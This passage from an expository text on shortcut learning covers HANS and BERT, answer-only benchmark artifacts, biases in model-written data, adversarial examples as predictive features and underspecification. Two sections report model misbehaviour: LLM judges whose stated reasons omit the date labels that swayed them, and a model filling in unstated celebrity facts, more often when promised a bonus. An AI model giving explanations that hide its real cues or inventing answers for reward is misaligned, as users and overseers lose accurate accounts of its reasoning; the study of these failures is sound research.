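McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs to the training set, making it about 8 percent larger. The pairs were built from the same 30 patterns as HANS but with different sentences. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100 percent for all three rules, and its score on ordinary MultiNLI pairs did not fall. ESIM, which had almost always followed the rules, also reached nearly 100 percent. DA improved least because it receives no word order and so cannot distinguish who paid whom, whatever examples it is trained on.

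These scores might only show that the networks had memorised the 30 patterns, so the researchers repeated the training while leaving out six patterns at a time. The results for BERT were mixed. Its score on swapped subjects and objects went from 0 to 100 percent even though it had not seen that pattern in training. But it failed completely on passive sentences:

| Passive pairs left out of training | Passive pairs still in training | BERT's score on those left out |
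|---|---|---|
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so the senators helped the managers (false) | only true conclusions | 0 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists", so the tourists supported the authors (true) | only false conclusions | 0 |

Before the extra training, BERT had scored 100 percent on the second kind. During that training, it apparently learned to give all passive sentences whichever answer the remaining examples had, replacing one shortcut with another. Training on the full set of counterexamples also raised its score on a different type of sentence, comparing cats and dogs, from 28 to 73 percent when the sentences were short, but only from 26 to 33 percent when they were long.

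If the different-similarity reading is right, another unintended cue should take over when the data change, as happened here. But the new cue came from another gap in the data, since every remaining passive example had the same answer. The full set of counterexamples had no such gap because it included passives with both answers.

### Answers without questions

Language models now learn from far more varied text, and most benchmarks for them take the form of multiple-choice questions. These can have artifacts too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on items it had not trained on. The results, in percent, include MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about pictures that the model did not see either:

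| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A second version came out after outside researchers found that picking the odd one out often gave the correct answer in the original. GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag meant to exclude flawed items, turned out to have answers that were easier to guess through shortcuts than those in the full set. These attempts at repair removed the shortcuts their designers knew about, but others remained.

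The 83 percent on TruthfulQA overstates the artifacts, because a model may use facts from its training to reject an option such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" without seeing the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving a classifier only six simple measurements of each answer, including its length and how many negations and hedging words it contained. With no knowledge of the world, the classifier still picked the true answer 68.9 percent of the time. The count of negations mattered most, and without it the score fell to 62.5 percent. Since TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, the true answer is often a denial.

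### When language models write the examples

Developers increasingly have language models write training and test data, which is faster and cheaper than paying people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training captions. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, reached 96 percent accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91 on Llama's and 86 on Mistral's, compared with 72 on the human-written hypotheses.

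The models repeated themselves much more than people had. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. A fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), lists the words that occur at least 80 percent of the time with one label. These are the most frequent ones for each label, with the number of times they occur:

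| Label | Human writers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans (128) | person (11,764) |
| Neutral | tall (418) | to (7,087) |
| Contradiction | sleeping (1,747) | swimming (16,281) |

Some of the models' telltale words, such as "There" and "couch", came from the sample answers in the instructions, which makes it more plausible that the same example influenced SNLI's workers. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88 percent on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72 percent on other human-written ones. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained some of the same patterns as the workers', in a stronger form.

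A dataset can have strong artifacts even when its labels are accurate. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels and 92.7 percent of SNLI's.

Model-written wrong answers cause similar problems in benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional options in MMLU-Pro, for example. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, but its invented answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues could tell the two apart almost perfectly using their six measurements.

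### From an artifact to its use

An artifact shows that a shortcut is available, but a model that receives the whole input does not necessarily use it, as Chandak and colleagues note about their own results. Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before any special training, and 41 percent afterwards. To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the answers change.

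Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether a trained network used ten patterns that help to predict the label in MultiNLI, including word overlap and negation. They had a language model edit each pattern out of a sample of sentence pairs without changing the relation between the two sentences. If the network's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell by a meaningful amount, the network had been using the pattern.

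BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The three that only BERT used all pointed to contradiction. Neither network used the tenth, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis "never" or "no", although it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about ten. A strong correlation in the data was therefore not enough to make a network rely on it. The edits could not keep the rest of a sentence the same and often removed several patterns at once, so they may exaggerate the effect of a single pattern.

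Namjoo and colleagues reversed the cues instead. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true answer was a short, plain statement. They tested classifiers trained on TruthfulQA to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of nine language models. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it must have been using the cues. When the researchers retrained it on 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs, chosen so that the cues no longer predicted the answer, its score rose to 45.0 percent. Four other classifiers also improved clearly, but the rest changed little or had not been badly misled to begin with. These results apply to the classifiers and do not show that the language models themselves answer questions this way.

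### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model can also learn to associate a subject with the grammar of the sentences about it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Both have the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb. This example is weak evidence by itself, since a model might say "France" in response to almost anything about Paris.

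Their main experiment was more controlled. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or the genre of a book, its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the usual pattern for each fact and with a pattern from another subject area. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion weights, in percent:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
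|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same type | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, while changing the pattern cut accuracy by more than half. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Random words in the usual pattern reduced the model's accuracy to 13 percent, so it did not rely on the pattern alone.

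To avoid giving other hints, Shaib and colleagues wrote all the sentences as vague statements that one thing is associated with another. This made the pattern unusually important. It was often the best evidence of which fact a sentence was about, and a person who had learned from the same sentences might have used it too. The experiment shows that models readily pick up this cue, but not how strongly ordinary text leads them to do so.

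Tests on existing models gave less uniform results. When asked whether tweets were positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent when the reworded instructions followed the usual pattern and 48 percent when they followed a pattern from another task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 percent in both cases. On an inference task, Llama 4 Maverick scored 84 percent with the usual pattern and 81 percent with another, so its score there hardly depended on the pattern.

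### Labels that should not matter

Many developers now use language models to judge other models' answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts. They gave the texts invented labels, such as the year of writing or the author's education, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual explanations 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped. For Claude 3 Haiku, the difference was 71 points on pieces of creative writing.

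A recent date can be a fair reason to trust a factual explanation, but there is no obvious reason it should make a story better. The explanations GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku gave for their choices never mentioned the dates. Two other models' explanations often did for the factual texts, and the dates still affected those models' choices. A model's own explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of the cues it used. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and each test used only 100 pairs of texts.

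### Following the text or filling in from memory

The most recent evidence is from October 2026, when *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models had to read a short text about a person and record their occupation, age group and country, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. The person shared a name with one of 995 celebrities but was someone else, such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg.

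The models recognised 93 to 99 percent of the names, so they could have answered from memory. None ever did so when the text contradicted their stored information about the celebrity. A model that depended on the name as BERT depended on word overlap would have failed here.

The results were different when the text left out the facts. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables, yet GPT-5.6 Luna recorded that she worked in entertainment. It filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same answer for an invented name. The difference was 14.9 points for age group and 6.8 for country. The other two models always answered that they could not tell. But Gemini rated job applicants with little information in their profiles 0.28 points higher for leadership, on a ten-point scale, if they had a celebrity's name.

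Almost all of GPT-5.6 Luna's additions (98.6 percent) were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have revealed the problem. The additions were mistakes if the task was to record what a text says, but they would have been welcome to someone who wanted to know about the singer.

When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every definite answer in the instructions, the difference for occupation rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points. When they added a reminder that the person might share a name with a celebrity but was not that celebrity, the difference fell to zero. It had taken thousands of new examples to stop BERT from relying on word overlap, but only one added instruction to remove this difference in GPT-5.6 Luna. The reminder also made the model less likely to record a person's gender when the text made it clear.

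## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People cannot see the cue that lets networks predict a patient's race from an X-ray, whereas they can easily notice telltale words, hospital markers and grassy backgrounds once someone points them out. Ordinary photographs also contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. Researchers found these patterns by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network change its answer. In the best-known case, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

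The usual method resembles training, except that it changes the picture's pixels instead of the network's weights. A program picks a wrong label and adjusts the pixels step by step to lower the loss for that label. After each step, it trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit, such as 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Pictures made to fool one network often fooled others too, and the other networks even gave the same wrong label, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Many researchers had at first blamed these mistakes on overfitting to accidental patterns in the training pictures, but in that case each network should have its own weak points.

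### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples work by changing patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture into a number. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, they scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. They then measure two things:

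usefulness = average of (label × feature)

robust usefulness = average of (label × feature) after an attacker has changed each picture, within the limit, to make the product as low as possible

A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label, and robustly useful if it still tends to match after an attacker alters the picture. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

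It may seem odd that a pattern can predict the label well and yet reverse under a change nobody can see. An invented example shows how this is possible. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose that in photographs of cats each number is 0.01 above or below average, according to a fixed pattern, and that in photographs of dogs the pattern is reversed. Suppose also that each number varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel is then almost worthless as a cue. But if a network adds up all 3,072 deviations, counting each as positive when it matches the cat pattern, the total for a typical cat is

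3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7

and for a typical dog −30.7. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.2 × √3,072 = 11.1, so the sign of the total is right for about 99.7 percent of the pictures. After scaling, the usefulness of this feature is 0.94. An attacker who changes every number by 0.02, about five steps of brightness, can move the total by 61.4 and turn a typical cat into a typical dog. The robust usefulness is therefore −0.94. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs do not vary independently, so real patterns must be more complicated than this one.

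Ordinary training does not favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well, because the loss depends only on the network's answers.

### Training on labels that all look wrong

To find out whether the patterns in adversarial examples predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on correctly labelled pictures.
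2. They chose a target class for each training picture. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, under which, for example, every cat might have the target "dog".
3. They altered each picture very slightly, until the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered and relabelled pictures alone.
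6. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a person, the altered pictures look just like the originals. Under the fixed rule every label therefore looks wrong, and with random targets nearly every label does. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures, in percent, for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes:

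| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is the more surprising of the two, because a network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would learn to call cats "dogs" and would get every ordinary test picture wrong.

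The new networks could have learned something true about the classes only from the tiny alterations. If these alterations had exploited quirks of the original network, the new networks would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped them classify ordinary photographs. The patterns must therefore occur in unaltered photographs and predict their class, so they are not noise. They are not a labelling error either, because the test pictures were labelled correctly.

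However, the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, so the patterns could come from habits of photography or image processing that both sets share. The experiment does not show whether the patterns would also predict the class in photographs from other sources.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the patterns from the data. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a program attacks each training picture and the network learns to classify the attacked version. For each picture in the training data, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until this network's last inner layer responded to it as it had to the original. The new picture then contained mainly the features that the attack-resistant network used. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way were accurate and fairly resistant to attacks, so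 changing the data alone had made networks less vulnerable. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, networks trained on them were accurate but had almost no resistance.

### Two measures of distance

A simple mathematical case in the same paper connects these results to similarity. Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and a learner that fits such data well measures distance in each direction relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Suppose that two classes differ by 2 units in a direction where members of a class vary by about 1, and by 0.2 units in a direction where they vary by about 0.05:

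2 / 1 = 2  0.2 / 0.05 = 4

The learner will rely more on the small difference because it is more dependable. A person comparing raw distances would think it negligible. An attacker can move an example from the middle of one class to the middle of the other by shifting it only 0.2 units in that direction.

Ilyas and colleagues show that vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that suits the data and the one that limits the attacker. People choose the second measure to match what they consider a small change. This mismatch is close to what the Dreyfuses called a different definition of "type". Adversarial training makes the learner use a blend of the two measures, which can reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks will not share our standard unless designers build it into training.

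### Replications and objections

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt at replication failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both initially sceptical, each repeated the relabelling experiment with their own code.

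Goh suspected that visible features might have leaked into the alterations. An attack that pushes a picture towards "dog" may make it slightly more dog-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only features mathematically guaranteed to be robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so leakage explains part of that result, and perhaps more than this simple classifier could detect. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule version is the stronger evidence.

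Eric Wallace objected that the new network might be copying the original one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures classified 49.7 percent of the test pictures correctly. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91 percent of real digits.

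Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a copy can be accurate only if the features it copies are useful. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green, and a new network could learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs. This is a good answer, and the experiment's design strengthens it. Under the fixed rule, the new label depends only on the picture's true class, so the labels contain no information about the original network. Anything the new network learned from the original must have come through the altered pixels.

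Nakkiran's objection limits the theory more. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) describes an attack that fools one network while keeping ten similar networks on the right answer. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule, using both this attack and the standard one. All figures are percentages:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
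| Success against a freshly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers after training on the relabelled pictures | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Answers that follow the visible content and the false rule | 40.4 | 75.9 |

The new attack works on its target about as well as the standard one, but it fools almost no other network, and a new network trained on its examples learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately from examples that use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist, and their original paper had said that other causes were possible.

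Networks do not always rely more on the hidden patterns than on the visible content. With the standard attack, the new network's answers matched the visible content 40.4 percent of the time and the hidden patterns 23.7 percent. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the answers matched the hidden patterns more often, at 33.2 percent compared with 27.3 percent for the visible content.

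Bad labels can produce adversarial examples even when the data contain no hidden pattern. Nakkiran made pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and gave 10 percent of them the wrong label. A simple rule could tell the black pictures from the white ones even after very large changes to the pixels. A network trained on these pictures was robust after its first pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, it changed its answer for almost every picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. This case fits the flawed-data reading well, because fitting the mislabelled examples caused the weakness.

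### Whether other learners use the patterns

Ilyas and colleagues judged whether a feature was useful only by training networks with labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They made one set of pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set without labels, by methods such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing added noise. Finally, they fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

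On CIFAR-10, the robust pictures gave at least 79 percent of the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary pictures. With the non-robust pictures, the least successful method reached only 31 percent of its usual accuracy. On a small version of ImageNet, the non-robust pictures gave 65 percent of the usual accuracy when networks learned from labels and 14 percent when they learned by removing noise. Adversarial examples rarely transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

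That conclusion is partly a matter of definition. The researchers had extracted the patterns with a network trained on labels, and a network trained only to fill in missing parts gains little from learning faint patterns that distinguish cats from dogs. The patterns still predict the class even if such a network doesn't learn them. But the result does count against the idea that any capable learner would find them. Li and colleagues also ran stronger attacks on networks trained on the supposedly robust data and found that the networks had little resistance. The data therefore explain less of the vulnerability than the original experiment suggested.

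Several explanations of adversarial examples do not involve useful features. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists some of them, including sharply curved boundaries between classes and networks that behave too much like linear functions, so that thousands of tiny changes add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with each other. These accounts can be true of some adversarial examples, or describe how a network responds to small changes, without contradicting the relabelling experiment. They would still need to explain why a network trained on the altered pictures does well on ordinary ones.

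*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medicine, and notes that the patterns generally look like noise to people when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a group of ordinary, unaltered test photographs that attack-resistant networks classify better than standard networks do. It presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these photographs, so a pattern that helps on average can still cause errors on particular pictures.

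### Whether people can guess the network's answer

A network's standard of similarity would be less foreign than it seems if people could see why the network gives its strange answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people. Participants saw pictures that had fooled networks and, in most of the experiments, guessed the network's label. Many of the pictures were abstract designs, such as a golden blob that a network had called a bagel. In every experiment, more than 80 percent of participants did better than chance.

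Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often people actually agreed with the network. The results, in percent, look very different:

| Task | People counted as above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract design: network's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Abstract design: network's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
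| Abstract design: guess the network's label out of 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Abstract design: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures like television static | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digit | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photograph with an altered corner | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Object with an altered surface | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. About 26 percent of blindfolded people would get two or more matches and 37 percent exactly one, so the method would count

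26 + ½ × 37 ≈ 45 percent

of them as agreeing with the network. The real participants did much better than that, so some agreement existed. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, people saw ten of the abstract designs with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the design, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. One design was a bright orange curve. Choosing among 1,000 labels, the network called it a volcano with over 99 percent confidence, but people could just as easily take it for a lighter or a table lamp. For a new set of pictures resembling static, people agreed with the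 network no more often than chance.

Both studies mostly used patterns that people could see, so we can learn little from them about the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest this may be due to the limits of our eyes rather than how we sort objects, since some alterations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make strange errors when an object's colour or pose changes, which people see clearly but ignore.

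Faint alterations may somewhat influence people too. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and others in which people saw altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds. Their accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, whereas networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. Elsayed's team had designed the alterations using a model of the human retina, which makes the effect less surprising. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an effect on people.

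Zhou and Firestone offer another reason why networks seem strange. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. An ordinary classifier has to pick a label from its list, so its output cannot show the difference. Some of its absurd answers may therefore be reasonable descriptions of what an object looks like, even though they are given as labels for what it is. This explanation fits the golden blob much better than the panda.

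### Noise, signal or artefact

Buckner points out that scientists recognise artefacts, which are patterns that come from the interaction between the world and the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives reliable information about where the light was, but it was never part of the scene, and its form depends on the lens. Someone who does not know how flares arise could easily mistake one for an object. Much of the debate overlooks artefacts and assumes that a pattern is either noise, which a network should ignore, or a real property of the object.

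Useful patterns of this kind can also occur in people. On Buckner's regular cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. The aura occurred nowhere else during his stay, so it perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

A pattern is not necessarily an artefact just because we cannot see it. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell where most people have three, so a bird may see real and striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Buckner also recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's answer to Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Quine thought that evolution had given us a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties, but expected mature sciences to outgrow it. Patterns that people find meaningless might therefore be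 useful to science. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, owes some of its success to such patterns.

Buckner therefore argues that researchers need to learn where such patterns come from before they dismiss them as errors or rely on them, and suggests three ways to do so:

- Classify the patterns and trace each type to its cause. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) made a start by separating features that are fragile only because something useless is mixed in from groups of weak features that become useful together.
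- Look for the same pattern with very different methods. One that appears whatever the method is less likely to come from the method.
- Find out whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. Treating the migraine would leave the forest as it was, whereas a pattern in a protein that chemists could use to make it fold differently would be more than an artefact.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether different methods find the same patterns. The patterns carry over between networks with different architectures, but much less well between networks trained in different ways, as Li and colleagues found. The test of intervention is hard to apply to photographs, because changing a faint pattern or the outline in a picture of a frog does not change the frog. Whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want from it. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek*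 film with lens flares, and a viewer who took one for a phaser beam would be mistaken about the story rather than about the light.

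## What decides when several cues fit the data

The Dreyfus brothers claimed that networks which agree on every training example may still differ on new cases. This holds for a network with two weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested the claim on a large network trained on realistic data. They trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI's sentence pairs, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

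### A hundred copies of BERT

On ordinary test pairs the copies were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

The copies differed much more on HANS, the dataset built to expose word-overlap shortcuts. The table gives their percentage accuracy on five kinds of pair where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

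| Premise and false conclusion | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist, so the artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors, so the doctors saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw, so the banker called the tourists | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists, so the presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 45 | 72 |
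| The senators were helped by the managers, so the senators helped the managers | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher who trained BERT only once could therefore have reported anything from 0 to 66 percent on swapped subjects and objects.

This confirms the modest form of the Dreyfuses' claim, since nearly 400,000 examples did not determine how the copies would treat a simple change of word order. But the brothers also wrote that such networks could differ "completely", and these did not, because all the copies favoured the shortcut to a degree that depended on chance. The average is below 50 percent in every row. No copy scored above 55 percent on the five kinds of pair taken together, and no copy scored below 93 percent when the word-overlap rule gave the right answer.

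McCoy and colleagues think that many settings of the weights give an almost equally low loss, and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them. The starting weights and the order of the examples then decide where training ends. They suggest fixing this with a stronger inductive bias or with training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also point out, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, that children hear very different sentences yet end up with similar grammars. The Dreyfuses had observed much the same about experts.

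### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on an in-distribution test but behave differently elsewhere.

They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the unintended cue improves the in-distribution score. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous. The ink reflects things the doctor knew that may not be visible in the photograph, so a network that ignored it would score lower. Every well-trained network should then have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, the intended solution would score just as well as the shortcut, so the score does not favor either.

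Retraining a network with different random numbers can therefore help to diagnose a fault. If the fault appears in some runs but not others, the data did not force it. A fault that appears in every run was not necessarily forced by the data either, because it could come from the inductive bias that the networks share.

In one medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina from the United States and India. The networks differed only in their random weights at the start of the last stage of training. The researchers then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUCs varied more between networks on the 287 pictures from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the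 networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly for the new type. A clinic that changed its camera could therefore get good or bad advice depending on those random weights.

The same study measured how far BERT relied on gender stereotypes when it rated the similarity of sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking". As on HANS, the 100 versions shared a tendency but differed in its strength. The correlation between BERT's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

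### Networks that make the same mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that image networks are remarkably alike. They asked whether two observers, human or artificial, tend to fail on the same pictures. Two accurate observers will often both be right just because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for chance. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

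expected overlap = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Error consistency, written κ, is the overlap beyond this as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

For example, two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the pictures. If the actual figure is 84 percent, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

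The researchers compared sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet, along with the brain-inspired CORnet-S and the people from the original texture study. These are some of the values for the cue-conflict images:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.08 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |

CORnet-S made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary network, and it shared hardly any more mistakes with humans than that network did. The highest agreement between mistakes in the study was 0.79, for two networks of different types, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were closer to people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

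However, κ depends only on whether each answer was right. If one network calls a cat an elephant and another calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing. The networks, unlike the people, had also all learned from the same photographs, so some of the networks' similarity may come from ImageNet rather than from a general property of neural networks.

Geirhos and colleagues left open why networks with different designs behave so similarly when copies of a single design often differ inside. The results for BERT suggest part of the answer. Two copies that are each 84 percent accurate would overlap on about 73 percent of the ordinary test pairs by chance. Since they gave the same label to 93.1 percent, their overlap was at least that large, and

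κ ≥ (0.931 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.74

The copies that scored between 0 and 66 percent on swapped subjects and objects were about as consistent on ordinary pairs as ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were on cue-conflict images. High consistency on one set of examples does not rule out large differences on another. Some of the shared errors may come from wrong labels, since McCoy and colleagues found doubtful labels among the pairs that every copy got wrong.

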